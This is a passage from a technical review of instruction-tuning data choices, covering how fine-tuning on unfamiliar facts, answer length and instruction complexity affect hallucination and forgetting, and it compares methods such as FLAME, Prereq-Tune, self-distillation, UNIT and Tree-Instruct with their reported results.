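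$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

GeoDe keeps the 25% of examples farthest from the classifier's boundary, where the classifier is most confident. It then relabels those on the "unknown" side and trains on the result.

An and colleagues measured success with a combined score out of 100, which is high only if a model both answers what it knows and abstains on what it doesn't. On TriviaQA, the source of the training data, GeoDe raised this score from R-Tuning's 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GeoDe scored 64.0 with Llama and 61.6 with Qwen, while R-Tuning scored 58.7 with both. Prompting the models to abstain when unsure did at least as well as R-Tuning on these questions, scoring 58.7 with Llama and 59.8 with Qwen.

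These gains are useful but modest, and the filter discards three-quarters of the examples. Those probably include many MaybeKnown facts, which were the most valuable training data in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. A builder who uses the filter could keep the MaybeKnown examples with their correct answers.

Relabelling also has to start again with every new base model because, as *KARL* (2026) points out, each model has different gaps, so the labels don't transfer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes an easier way to choose which answers to relabel, which uses the probability the model gives to its own answer and needs no reference answers. In tests on six models, it found no difference between this method and using correctness labels. However, the method misses wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability, and those are the errors a user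 is least likely to notice.

Whether a model abstains can depend heavily on the prompt. In an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left this instruction out, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Builders should therefore include the instruction in the system prompt and test the model with the prompts it will receive in use.

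### Rewriting answers from the model's own knowledge

Relabelling a whole answer makes sense when it contains one fact. A 600-word biography with three unknown facts is still mostly usable, and replacing it with "I don't know" would teach the model to refuse a request it could largely satisfy. The alternative is to rewrite the answer. FLAME, the method that Lin and colleagues developed from their pilot study on biographies, does this with answers from the base model itself:

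1. Tune a first version of the model on human-written answers, and ask it which instructions need a factual response. A request for a brief history of coffee does, while a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't.
2. For each factual instruction, show the base model five similar instructions with their human answers, sample 10 answers to the new one, and use these as the targets.
3. Keep the human answers to all other instructions, and tune the base model on the combined data.
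4. Use the tuned model to write several answers to each of a larger set of instructions, and score how well each one follows the instruction. Build preference pairs from the scores.
5. For factual instructions, build additional pairs by checking the claims in each answer against retrieved documents. Prefer the answer with the largest share of correct claims to the one with the smallest, but discard the pair if the two differ much in how well they follow the instruction.
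6. Run preference training on both sets of pairs.

Lin and colleagues applied this to Llama-2 70B with 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, and tested the models on biographies of 183 people.

| Training | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| FLAME's mixture of human and model answers | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
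| Human answers, then standard preference training | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME's mixture, then standard preference training | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FLAME's mixture, then FLAME's preference training | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

The full method scored 5.6 points higher than standard training, and 4.0 of those points came from changing the instruction-tuning data. Instruction following didn't suffer, as a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time. Sorting the instructions mattered for this, because a model tuned on its own answers to every instruction won only 48.1% of comparisons with the standard model, which was trained on human answers.

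Later tests on smaller models did not reproduce FLAME's gain in factual accuracy. With Llama-3-8B, Liu, Chang and colleagues found that biographies were slightly less accurate after FLAME's instruction-tuning step (30.3%) than after ordinary tuning (32.7%). Becker and colleagues also found no benefit with Qwen3-4B. A likely reason is that smaller models put more errors into their own answers. A builder with a small model shouldn't expect FLAME's published gain.

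Becker and colleagues tried two ways of fixing this. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's answer, checks each claim against Wikipedia and has another model write a new answer from the claims that pass. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and removes the claims that the base model can't recall, using the question test described earlier. If too little remains, the rewriter turns the answer into a refusal. About 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge passed the test, so most of the content of the human answers was kept.

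| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Refusals (of 500 biographies) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Compared with training on the human answers, Recall Rewrite cut supported claims by about half and unsupported ones by nearly four-fifths, partly because the model refused half of the requests. On biographies, it refused almost only when asked about people for whom the standard model made things up, but in a second test with a wider range of subjects, it also refused some well-known ones. The rewriting also takes a lot of computation, since each claim needs five questions, ten sampled answers and a judgement on each answer. UNIT, a claim filter that needs less computation and is covered in the next section, scored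 45.1% with almost no loss of supported claims.

### Teaching the missing facts first

According to the imitation argument, a model learns to guess from tuning examples that it can't answer by recalling a fact. A model that already knew every fact in the tuning data would therefore not learn to guess. Liu, Chang and colleagues create this situation artificially with Prereq-Tune, which uses two sets of LoRA parameters that developers can train separately and remove later.

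In the first step, they break the target answers into single statements, such as "John Estes was born in 1987", and paraphrase each one several times. They train a "knowledge LoRA" on these statements. In the second step, they freeze it and train a "skill LoRA" on the actual task, such as writing biographies. When the model goes into use, they remove the knowledge LoRA. If θ₀ stands for the base model's parameters, the two steps are

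$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\ \text{statements})$$

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\ \text{task})$$

and the final model is θ₀ + Δ_skill. During the second step, the model can find John Estes's birth year in the knowledge LoRA, so training rewards recall.

The stronger version of the method uses invented people. One knowledge LoRA might contain only the birth year of a fictional Avery Linwood, and another only her birthplace. The skill LoRA trains with each in turn, and the target biography includes only the facts in the current knowledge LoRA. The skill LoRA can therefore do well only by learning to use whichever facts are available and leave out the rest.

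With Llama-3-8B, this method raised the accuracy of biographies of real people from 32.7% to 45.3%, and of answers about medical subjects from 69.9% to 74.4%. Training on the same invented biographies without the first step gave only 15.4% accuracy on real people, so the gain depended on the knowledge LoRA. The biographies were also shorter, with 16 claims instead of 21, but the method still did better when Liu, Chang and colleagues compared models that wrote similar numbers of claims. Gains on short questions were much smaller, from 46.4% to 47.9% on PopQA.

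A further test showed that the skill LoRA had learned to use whatever knowledge was available. The researchers trained two new knowledge LoRAs on conflicting facts about the same invented people, such as Mira Telka being an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The model's answers matched the attached LoRA's facts about 95% of the time.

The method requires a second model to write the paraphrases and more training runs than ordinary tuning. It also discards the new facts, because the builder removes the LoRA that holds them, so it is suitable for teaching a format or a skill from data full of unfamiliar facts, but not for teaching the facts themselves.

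### Self-distillation and frozen parameters

Kaplan and colleagues wanted a model to learn new facts without forgetting old ones. They first reproduced the forgetting by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%. It then learned the unknown answers, and its accuracy on those well-known facts fell to 78%.

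Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss. They train for one epoch on known examples only, save a frozen copy of the model as a "teacher", and then continue with the full data. The loss is now

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta)$$

$$L_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \tau^2 \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{j}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)}_{\text{teacher},\,j} \,\big\|\, p^{(\tau)}_{\theta,\,j}\big)$$

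The first term is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss. The second compares the teacher's probabilities for each token *j* with those of the model being trained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the temperature τ makes both sets of probabilities more or less concentrated before the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues use λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

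A model can learn a new fact while the penalty holds it to its old predictions, as a simplified calculation with λ = 1 and τ = 1 shows. For a single token, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and ordinary training's targets. Suppose the teacher gives the invented city of Bergadena a 60% probability of being in Italy, 30% in Spain and 10% in Greece, and the new fact is that it is in Greece. Ordinary training pushes the probability of Greece towards 100%. With the penalty, the best probabilities are 55% for Greece, 30% for Italy and 15% for Spain. The model now answers "Greece", but training stops raising that probability much sooner, so it should do less to disturb what the model has learned about Milan and other similar names.

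With self-distillation, accuracy on the well-known facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with about 15 points for ordinary tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% with ordinary tuning. Self-distillation also prevented about 80% of the forgetting in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The protection seems to come from preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers. In a test with 10,000 invented places, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked almost as well as applying it to all tokens, but applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. Methods that limit how much the parameters change were much less effective. The best of them, training with LoRA, left accuracy at 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation.

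Using the untouched base model as the teacher slowed learning and gave the worst accuracy on old facts of any teacher tested, possibly because the penalty then also hindered learning the new question format. Each training step also takes more compute, because the teacher has to process the same text.

If the new facts are unwanted, a simpler option is to train only the attention parameters. As the previous section noted, this protected the old facts in the small model and kept out nearly all the new ones. The model still learned the task, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training questions. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, however, training all the attention parameters no longer prevented forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues had to train just one matrix in each attention layer, so a setting that works on a small model may not work on a larger one.

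Both methods also worked on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs and tested it on 229 facts it had known well before tuning. They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the model's answers with reference answers.

| Training on Alpaca | Final factual accuracy | Fall from peak | AlpacaEval |
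|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | – | 38.8% |
| Ordinary tuning | 79.5% | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 86.0% | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

The differences are small in absolute terms, since 7.4 points is 17 questions. AlpacaEval scores also varied by one or two points between runs of the same model, so self-distillation's lead there is weak evidence of an improvement.

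The highest factual accuracy in the table, 86.9%, came from ordinary tuning after three epochs. Stopping then would have preserved the facts without any new method. But Kaplan and colleagues chose when to stop based on instruction following, which was best after four epochs, and by then factual accuracy had dropped to 80.3%. A builder who monitors only instruction following could easily miss the drop.

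### An audit before and after tuning

None of these methods is reliable enough to use without testing, and a single accuracy score can't distinguish the failures. A better audit uses two sets of questions, some that the base model reliably answers and others that it can't answer. It works as follows:

1. Run SliCK on questions from the areas where people will use the model. Include some that resemble the tuning data in subject and in the kinds of names they contain, because forgetting is most likely there.
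2. Run it again, and keep only the questions that were HighlyKnown both times or Unknown both times. In the repeat test by Li, Fu and colleagues, 9% of HighlyKnown facts changed category without any training. Without this step, some of that noise would look like forgetting.
3. Remove any question whose answer appears in the tuning data, and check the reference answers to the Unknown ones.
4. Before tuning, record how many answers in each set are correct, wrong or abstentions. Do this even for the known set. The 229 facts in the Alpaca test were all HighlyKnown, but the base model got only 82% of them right in the evaluation itself.
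5. Repeat the count at several points during tuning and on the finished model, using the system prompt it will have in use.

The following table shows what the results might look like. All the numbers are invented.

| Model (invented data) | Known: correct | Known: wrong | Known: abstained | Unknown: correct | Unknown: wrong | Unknown: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 485 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 455 | 40 |
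| Ordinary tuning | 410 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 480 | 10 |
| "I don't know" relabelling | 330 | 15 | 155 | 5 | 70 | 425 |
| Self-distillation | 475 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 460 | 35 |

Ordinary tuning caused both failures. Wrong answers to known questions rose from 10 to 85, which is factual forgetting. Wrong answers to unknown questions rose only from 455 to 480, because the base model was already guessing nearly every time. Tuning also removed most of the little caution the model had, cutting its abstentions on unknown questions from 40 to 10.

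Self-distillation has nearly eliminated the forgetting, but the model still makes up an answer to 92% of the questions it can't answer. Relabelling has reduced that to 14%, but it has also led the model to abstain on 155 questions the base model could answer. These abstentions might reflect excessive caution or real forgetting. To find out which, the builder can ask the 155 questions again with an instruction to give a best guess. If most of the guesses are right, the model has retained the facts and the labels need to be improved.

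With 500 questions in each set, a result near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the builder should ignore small differences. The table also doesn't show which model is best, since that depends on what users ask and how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. If half the questions are unknown to the model, relabelling scores 25 points per 100 questions and self-distillation scores 0. If only a tenth are unknown, relabelling scores about 55 and self-distillation about 73.

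## How detailed the answers should be

A correct answer to "Tell me about Paris" can be one sentence long or forty. Most people want more than one sentence, and training on long answers has produced strong small models. But longer answers usually make more claims, and the base model may not have learned whether the additional claims are true.

### Evidence for longer answers

LIMA, a 2023 dataset (not the later reasoning dataset LIMO), was an early sign that instruction tuning could work well with a small number of detailed answers. Its builders took 750 well-rated questions and answers from online communities, wrote another 250 examples themselves, and aimed for a uniform style across all 1,000.

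In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected 1,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples by answer length alone, taking the longest, and tuned Llama-2-7B on them. On 1,030 new instructions, GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a LIMA-tuned model 46.3% of the time, and the LIMA-tuned model's answers 28.3% of the time. The model also beat one tuned on all of Alpaca and one tuned on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 rated highest. GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest examples only 3.5 out of 5, so a builder who selected data by those ratings would have missed them.

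Answers can be too short. In *InstructReplay* (2026), three instruction-tuned models gave shorter replies to other requests after further training on 9,600 factual questions with short answers. One model, asked for a letter in lowercase, wrote a single sentence and ignored the lowercase requirement. Across 60 tuned versions, the change in answer length had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the change in accuracy on a test of instruction following. However, on questions the original model got right, failures were rarest when the new answer was within 25% of the original's length, and much more common when it was far shorter or far longer.

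### How much is the judge's taste

Much of the evidence for long answers comes from language models acting as judges. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two biases in these judges, one toward longer answers and one toward specific details, such as numbers, technical terms and cited authorities, whether or not those details are correct. The second bias is more worrying here because an invented citation could raise an answer's score.

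Researchers can correct scores for answer length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a statistical model of the judge's choices to predict what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. The corrected scores agree better with human ratings. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) instead compares answers of similar length. It finds that preference training improved answers, but ordinary AlpacaEval scores exaggerated the gain.

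Zhao and colleagues ran several checks of their own:

- They stopped the rival Alpaca models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made the answers about equally long. The judges still preferred the model tuned on the longest examples.
- They let their best Llama-2-7B model write more, which made its answers 38% longer on average. Its win rate slipped from 7.88% to 7.83%.
- They asked people to compare the model with one tuned on all of Alpaca, and told them to ignore length. It won 71% of 425 comparisons.

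A preference for longer answers alone can't explain these results. The longest examples didn't always beat LIMA, though: with Llama-2-13B, they gave a 4.80% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with LIMA's 5.64%. Choosing the longest answers also changes the mix of instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

None of these checks counted false claims. Zhao and colleagues tested factual knowledge and found small gains, but on benchmarks such as multiple-choice exams, where a model can't add invented details to its answer. Judges can prefer answers that are less accurate. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), standard preference training raised the hallucination rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 11% to 15%. A version that also took factual accuracy into account reduced hallucination, and helpfulness fell slightly for only one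 of seven models, so helpfulness and accuracy don't always conflict.

### Copying the style of someone who knows more

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. False answers may be longer only because models ramble when a question is hard, so testing whether length causes errors requires changing the length of the training answers.

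In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to cut the answers in the LIMA dataset to about a fifth of their length by removing detail that the questions didn't need. LLaMA-2 7B wrote answers less than half as long when tuned on the shortened version as when tuned on the original.

Four people with PhDs in science or engineering compared the two models. They read each answer in full and looked up every factual phrase in several sources. Ghosh and colleagues avoided crowd workers, who tend to reward a confident style without checking the facts.

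| Finding | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both accurate, original LIMA more detailed and preferred | 11.5% |
| Both accurate, with different information | 16.5% |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5% |
| Only the original LIMA model made up facts to prolong its answer | 32.5% |
| Only the original LIMA model got the core facts wrong | 18.0% |

A model tuned on the original answers began sensibly when asked about Einstein's major works after 1915, but then listed papers that do not exist, such as "On the Quantum Theory of the Silver Atom".

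The table probably overstates the benefit of short answers, because the evaluators had no category for questions where only the short-answer model was wrong. When GPT-4 rated factual accuracy from 1 to 5, the two models scored almost the same, 2.32 with the original answers and 2.31 with the short ones. But shortening the answers raised the score from 2.94 to 3.16 when Ghosh and colleagues trained with LoRA instead of updating the whole model.

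LoRA and full fine-tuning also changed the models in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each tuned model's token probabilities differed from the base model's. With LoRA on LLaMA-2 7B, the divergence was 0.48 in the first 5% of each sentence and 0.13 in the rest. The model had mostly learned how to begin a sentence, and then continued much as the base model would. With full fine-tuning, the figures were 1.08 and 0.59, so the content changed too.

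Some of that new content came from the wrong training examples. One fully tuned model answered that the longest word in English was "Hooptown U.S.A." The evaluators traced this to a training answer about Spokane, which has that nickname and hosts the world's largest basketball tournament. The model apparently drew on that answer because "longest" is similar to "largest." The evaluators attributed 87% of 1,000 false phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

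Tracing a phrase to the training data takes judgement, and a large dataset will contain many matching phrases by chance. The comparison with LoRA is therefore more informative than the 87% alone, since both kinds of model were trained on the same data. But the full fine-tuning may have been unusually damaging. Ghosh and colleagues used one learning rate for both methods, five times the rate in the UNIT experiments described below, and the fully tuned Mistral-7B models often scored close to the minimum of 1. With a lower learning rate, a model might borrow much less.

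### Finding the uncertain claims with UNIT

Shortening every answer also removes details that the model learned in pretraining. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, target only the details the model is uncertain about. They point to a LIMA answer that cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. A base model may well have learned that these cells migrate without learning the citation.

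Their method, UNIT, works as follows:

1. A language model splits each training answer into separate claims.
2. At every token of a claim, the base model lists its most probable alternatives. A second model judges whether each alternative would keep the meaning, contradict it or do neither.
3. The probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the probability of those that keep or contradict it, gives the token's claim-conditioned probability (CCP). Multiplying the CCPs and subtracting the result from 1 gives the claim's uncertainty.
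4. The most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset count as unfamiliar.
5. One version, UNIT-cut, has GPT-4o write a new answer from the remaining claims, or an apology if none remain. The other, UNIT-ref, keeps the original answer and adds a "reflection" that lists the uncertain claims. If there are more than ten, it says only that the model is unsure about most of the answer.

In symbols, if *M*_t is the set of alternatives at token *t* that keep the meaning and *C*_t the set that contradict it,

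$$\text{CCP}_t = \frac{\sum_{v \in M_t} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in M_t \cup C_t} P(v)}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = 1 - \prod_t \text{CCP}_t$$

For example, a model might claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Where the answer names the city, the model might give these invented probabilities: 0.6 to "Warsaw", 0.1 to "Warszawa", 0.2 to "Kraków" and 0.1 to "a", which would start a different kind of statement. The CCP is the probability of the two names for Warsaw divided by the probability of all three city names, which is 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. If every other token has a CCP of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.22. Perplexity would also penalise the 0.1 on "a", but CCP leaves it out, which helps to separate unknown facts from unfamiliar wording.

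The cutoff is relative, however. A quarter of the claims count as uncertain even if the model knows them all.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B for three epochs on LFRQA, a set of 14,016 human-written answers with about nine claims each. In some runs they added LIMA, whose answers average 44 claims. They measured truthfulness by checking claims in 500 biographies. To measure informativeness, they had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from a LIMA-tuned model and told it to ignore correctness. The informativeness score is the win rate plus half the tie rate.

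| Model and data | Truthfulness: ordinary | UNIT-cut | UNIT-ref | Informativeness: ordinary | UNIT-cut | UNIT-ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50.2 | 70.5 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8 | 64.3 | 45.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 49.6 | 54.4 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 39.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6 | 49.9 | 46.9 | 36.3 | 44.7 | 43.4 |

The first two rows show the trade-off. Adding LIMA's detailed answers to ordinary training made Llama more informative but less truthful. UNIT-cut raised truthfulness in all 16 combinations of model and data that Wu and colleagues tried, by an average of 11 points on biographies, but always made Llama less informative. Qwen's informativeness on biographies rose in half of the combinations and fell in the rest, so the loss from caution may be smaller for a stronger model. Becker and colleagues also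 found little loss when they tested UNIT on Qwen3-4B.

UNIT-cut also shortens the answers, which could explain some of its benefit. Deleting a random quarter of the claims would test this. Becker and colleagues' main experiment suggests that familiarity matters too, because their answers with more known claims were longer and still produced more accurate models. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that text a model had written and judged to be true often made better training data than correct reference answers.

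UNIT-ref kept truthfulness and informativeness about the same on average, as intended, because it doesn't change the answers, but its warnings were weak. Wu and colleagues scored the warnings by averaging the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged, so random flagging would score 50%. Their models scored between 50% and 55%. Even the best possible cutoff on the CCP scores would have reached only 57% to 66%, because models often assign high confidence to false claims and low confidence to true ones.

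### A biography with ten claims

Suppose a training set includes this answer about an invented botanist:

> Marta Vidal, born in 1882, was a Spanish botanist who studied in Barcelona and specialised in alpine mosses. She married the engineer Pau Serra. In 1921 she published a guide to the plants of the Pyrenees, and in 1930 she won a medal for it.

Count the guide and its date as two claims, and the answer makes ten. Suppose the base model doesn't know her birth year, her husband or the medal. The builder has three options:

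| Choice | Training answer | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | All ten claims | Stating birth years, spouses and prizes that it can't recall |
| Delete | "Marta Vidal was a Spanish botanist who studied in Barcelona and specialised in alpine mosses. In 1921, at the age of 39, she published a guide to the plants of the Pyrenees." | Writing a shorter biography, mostly from memory |
| Mark | All ten claims, then "I am not sure about her birth year, her marriage or her medal" | Stating the same three claims, then flagging them |

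With the birth year deleted, the answer still gives the age of 39, which the model now has no grounds for. UNIT would probably label the age certain because the original answer had already given 1882 and 1921, which make it easy to predict. A builder should therefore check the rewritten answer again.

Suppose the tuned model writes about other botanists. It gets 90% of the seven familiar kinds of claim right, but only 30% of birth years, spouses and prizes. An average biography has 7.2 true claims and 2.8 false ones if it includes all ten kinds, and 6.3 true claims and 0.7 false ones if it leaves out the three doubtful kinds. Leaving them out removes 0.9 true claims and 2.1 false ones, so it is worthwhile if a false claim does at least 43% as much harm as a true one does good.

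Marking leaves all 2.8 false claims in place. A model that flags 40% of false claims and 30% of true ones would score 55% on Wu and colleagues' measure. It would flag 1.1 false claims and 2.2 true ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be about correct statements.

### Facts and reasoning

The evidence of harm concerns details a model has to recall. FLAME's pilot study used biographies, and Wu and colleagues applied UNIT only to requests for information, which make up 171 of LIMA's 1,022 examples. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold for data that teaches step-by-step mathematics.

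Reasoning adds a different kind of detail. A worked solution to 37 × 24 is longer than the answer 888, but it leaves the model less to guess because each line follows from the previous one. UNIT isn't suitable for judging such steps, because a model can be confident in a step that follows from an earlier mistake. If *a* = 2 + 2 and *b* = *a* + 1, a model that wrongly writes *a* = 3 may then be confident that *b* = 4.

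Longer reasoning isn't always better. Xie and colleagues found that models with longer outputs were generally more accurate after training on two datasets. On a third, however, standard tuning produced the longest outputs but much lower accuracy than the other methods. Very long solutions can also be a poor match for small models, which matters when choosing who writes them.

Explanation and structure can improve an answer without adding many facts. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers, keeping the content but improving the presentation and level of detail. The tuned model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, even though its own answers became slightly shorter.

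A builder has to make this distinction within each answer, because reasoning can include recalled facts, like the year of death in Dang and colleagues' anniversary task. The builder could put that year in the question and leave every arithmetic step in the answer.

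## How complex the instructions should be

Developers can also make an example harder by changing its instruction. Since 2023, they have often rewritten simple instructions as complex ones or searched large datasets for the hardest examples. In most experiments, models trained on the harder data do better, but harder instructions usually come with longer answers, and few experiments separate the effects of difficulty and length.

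### Two ways to make an instruction harder

The best-known method is Evol-Instruct. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *WizardLM*, had ChatGPT rewrite the 52,000 Alpaca instructions over four rounds. In each round, ChatGPT applied one of six operations, chosen at random, to each instruction. Five of them make the instruction harder. The table gives an invented rewrite of "Suggest ways to reduce air pollution" for each one.

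| Operation | Possible rewrite | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constraint | Suggest ways to reduce air pollution in under 50 words | A requirement |
| Deepen | Suggest ways to reduce air pollution and explain how each affects lung disease | Facts |
| Make concrete | Suggest ways to reduce nitrogen dioxide from diesel buses in Kraków | More specific facts |
| Add reasoning steps | Compare three ways to reduce air pollution step by step, then choose one | Reasoning |
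| Complicate the input | Use this table of a town's emissions to decide which source to cut first | Data to read and use |

The sixth operation replaces the instruction with a new one of similar length and difficulty on a rarer topic, such as light pollution near observatories. Xu and colleagues let each harder rewrite add only 10 to 20 words because they expected, without testing it, that too many extremely complex instructions would stop the model from generalising.

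ChatGPT also wrote the answers. Xu and colleagues discarded a rewritten instruction if its answer contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words, because such an answer suggested that ChatGPT couldn't handle the request. This rule limits the difficulty to what ChatGPT can do, regardless of the model being trained.

The process produced 250,000 instructions. Xu and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them and compared the result with Vicuna, a LLaMA model tuned on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In human comparisons, their model's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on a test set they had built, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test set.

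Evol-Instruct can change an instruction's subject as well as its difficulty, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Instruct*, tried to keep the subject fixed. Their prompt asks GPT-4 to do three things:

1. Parse the instruction into a tree that shows how its concepts relate.
2. Add a chosen number of nodes to the tree, each a meaningful noun or verb.
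3. Turn the larger tree back into a fluent instruction.

Tree-Instruct measures difficulty by the number of nodes it adds to an instruction. Zhao, Yu and colleagues applied both Tree-Instruct and Evol-Instruct's deepening to the instruction "Implementing effective strategies to curb environmental pollutants in the atmosphere". With ten added nodes, the instruction requires strategies at different altitudes that reduce emissions from factories and vehicles, monitor them with specialised equipment and enforce regulations. After three rounds of deepening, it requires methods "anchored in cutting-edge quantum and classical scientific principles" that also protect the planet's ecological balance. The deepened version is longer and grander, but it is less clear what a good answer would contain. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated the new instructions' consistency with the originals at 0.69 for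 Tree-Instruct and 0.56 for deepening.

### What the extra nodes achieved

To measure the effect of complexity, Zhao, Yu and colleagues took 1,000 random examples from Alpaca-GPT4, made three harder versions of the set, and had GPT-4 write new answers. They tuned LLaMA 2 on each version. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval questions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

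| Training set | Examples | Total tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 1,000 | 186,000 | 46.0% |
| 3 added nodes | 1,000 | 386,000 | 59.5% |
| 6 added nodes | 1,000 | 547,000 | 66.4% |
| 10 added nodes | 1,000 | 609,000 | 72.7% |
| Evol-Instruct deepening | 1,000 | 557,000 | 64.2% |
| More original instructions | 4,000 | 757,000 | 55.9% |

The last row controls for the number of training tokens. The 4,000 simple examples contain 24% more tokens than the ten-node set, but the model trained on them had a win rate 16.8 points lower. Extra tokens therefore can't explain most of the gain.

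However, the control does not account for the length of individual answers. An average ten-node example has about 610 tokens, compared with about 190 in the control. The ten nodes added only 34 words to the pollution instruction, so most of the extra tokens are probably in the answers. As the previous section described, the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers made a better training set than all of Alpaca, and model judges tend to favour long answers. A stronger control would pair the original 1,000 instructions with answers as long as those in the ten-node set.

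Another experiment suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Zhao, Yu and colleagues added three nodes to instructions in 1,147 of 6,206 conversations between people and GPT-4. LLaMA 2's win rate rose from 84.6% to 86.2%, even though its answers became about 3% shorter. But the gain is only 13 questions, so it could be due to chance.

### Whether to train from easy to hard

Even if harder instructions are useful, a model might learn them better after training on easier ones, an approach called curriculum learning. Zhao, Yu and colleagues tested this by training on their three sets in several orders, spending a third of the steps on each set and keeping the total number of steps the same.

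| Training order | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ten-node set only | 72.7% |
| Easy to hard | 71.0% |
| Hard to easy | 65.1% |
| All three mixed | 62.6% |

The researchers concluded that complex examples alone may be enough. Training on only these examples beat the easy-to-hard order by just 14 questions, so it is safer to conclude that the easier versions added nothing measurable. The easy-to-hard order may have beaten the hard-to-easy order partly because it ended with the longest answers, which the model would then have been more likely to imitate.

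CAMPUS, a method that adapts the order to the model as it learns, gave the opposite result. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning*, trained models on a mixture of school mathematics problems, code and shared ChatGPT conversations. CAMPUS works as follows:

1. Sort the dataset from easy to hard in four ways: by length, by variety of vocabulary, by the model's loss, and by a score from a separate model. The scoring model learns to tell examples that the language model has already trained on from new ones.
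2. Take the next batch from each of the four lists and measure the language model's perplexity on it.
3. Train on the batch with the lowest perplexity.
4. If that batch came from the loss list or the score list, re-sort the rest of the list, because the model has changed. Then repeat from step 2.

The batches also shrink as the examples get harder. After *t* of its *T* batches, a list has contributed this fraction of its examples:

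$$s(t) = \sqrt{\frac{t}{T}\,(1 - 0.01^2) + 0.01^2}$$

At the halfway point, *s* is about 0.71, so the easiest 71% of the list takes up half of the batches and the hardest 29% the other half.

Li, Lu and colleagues compared levels of difficulty by splitting the data into thirds, in the order CAMPUS had used it, and tuning LLaMA-7B on each third.

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Conversation (out of 10) | Average |
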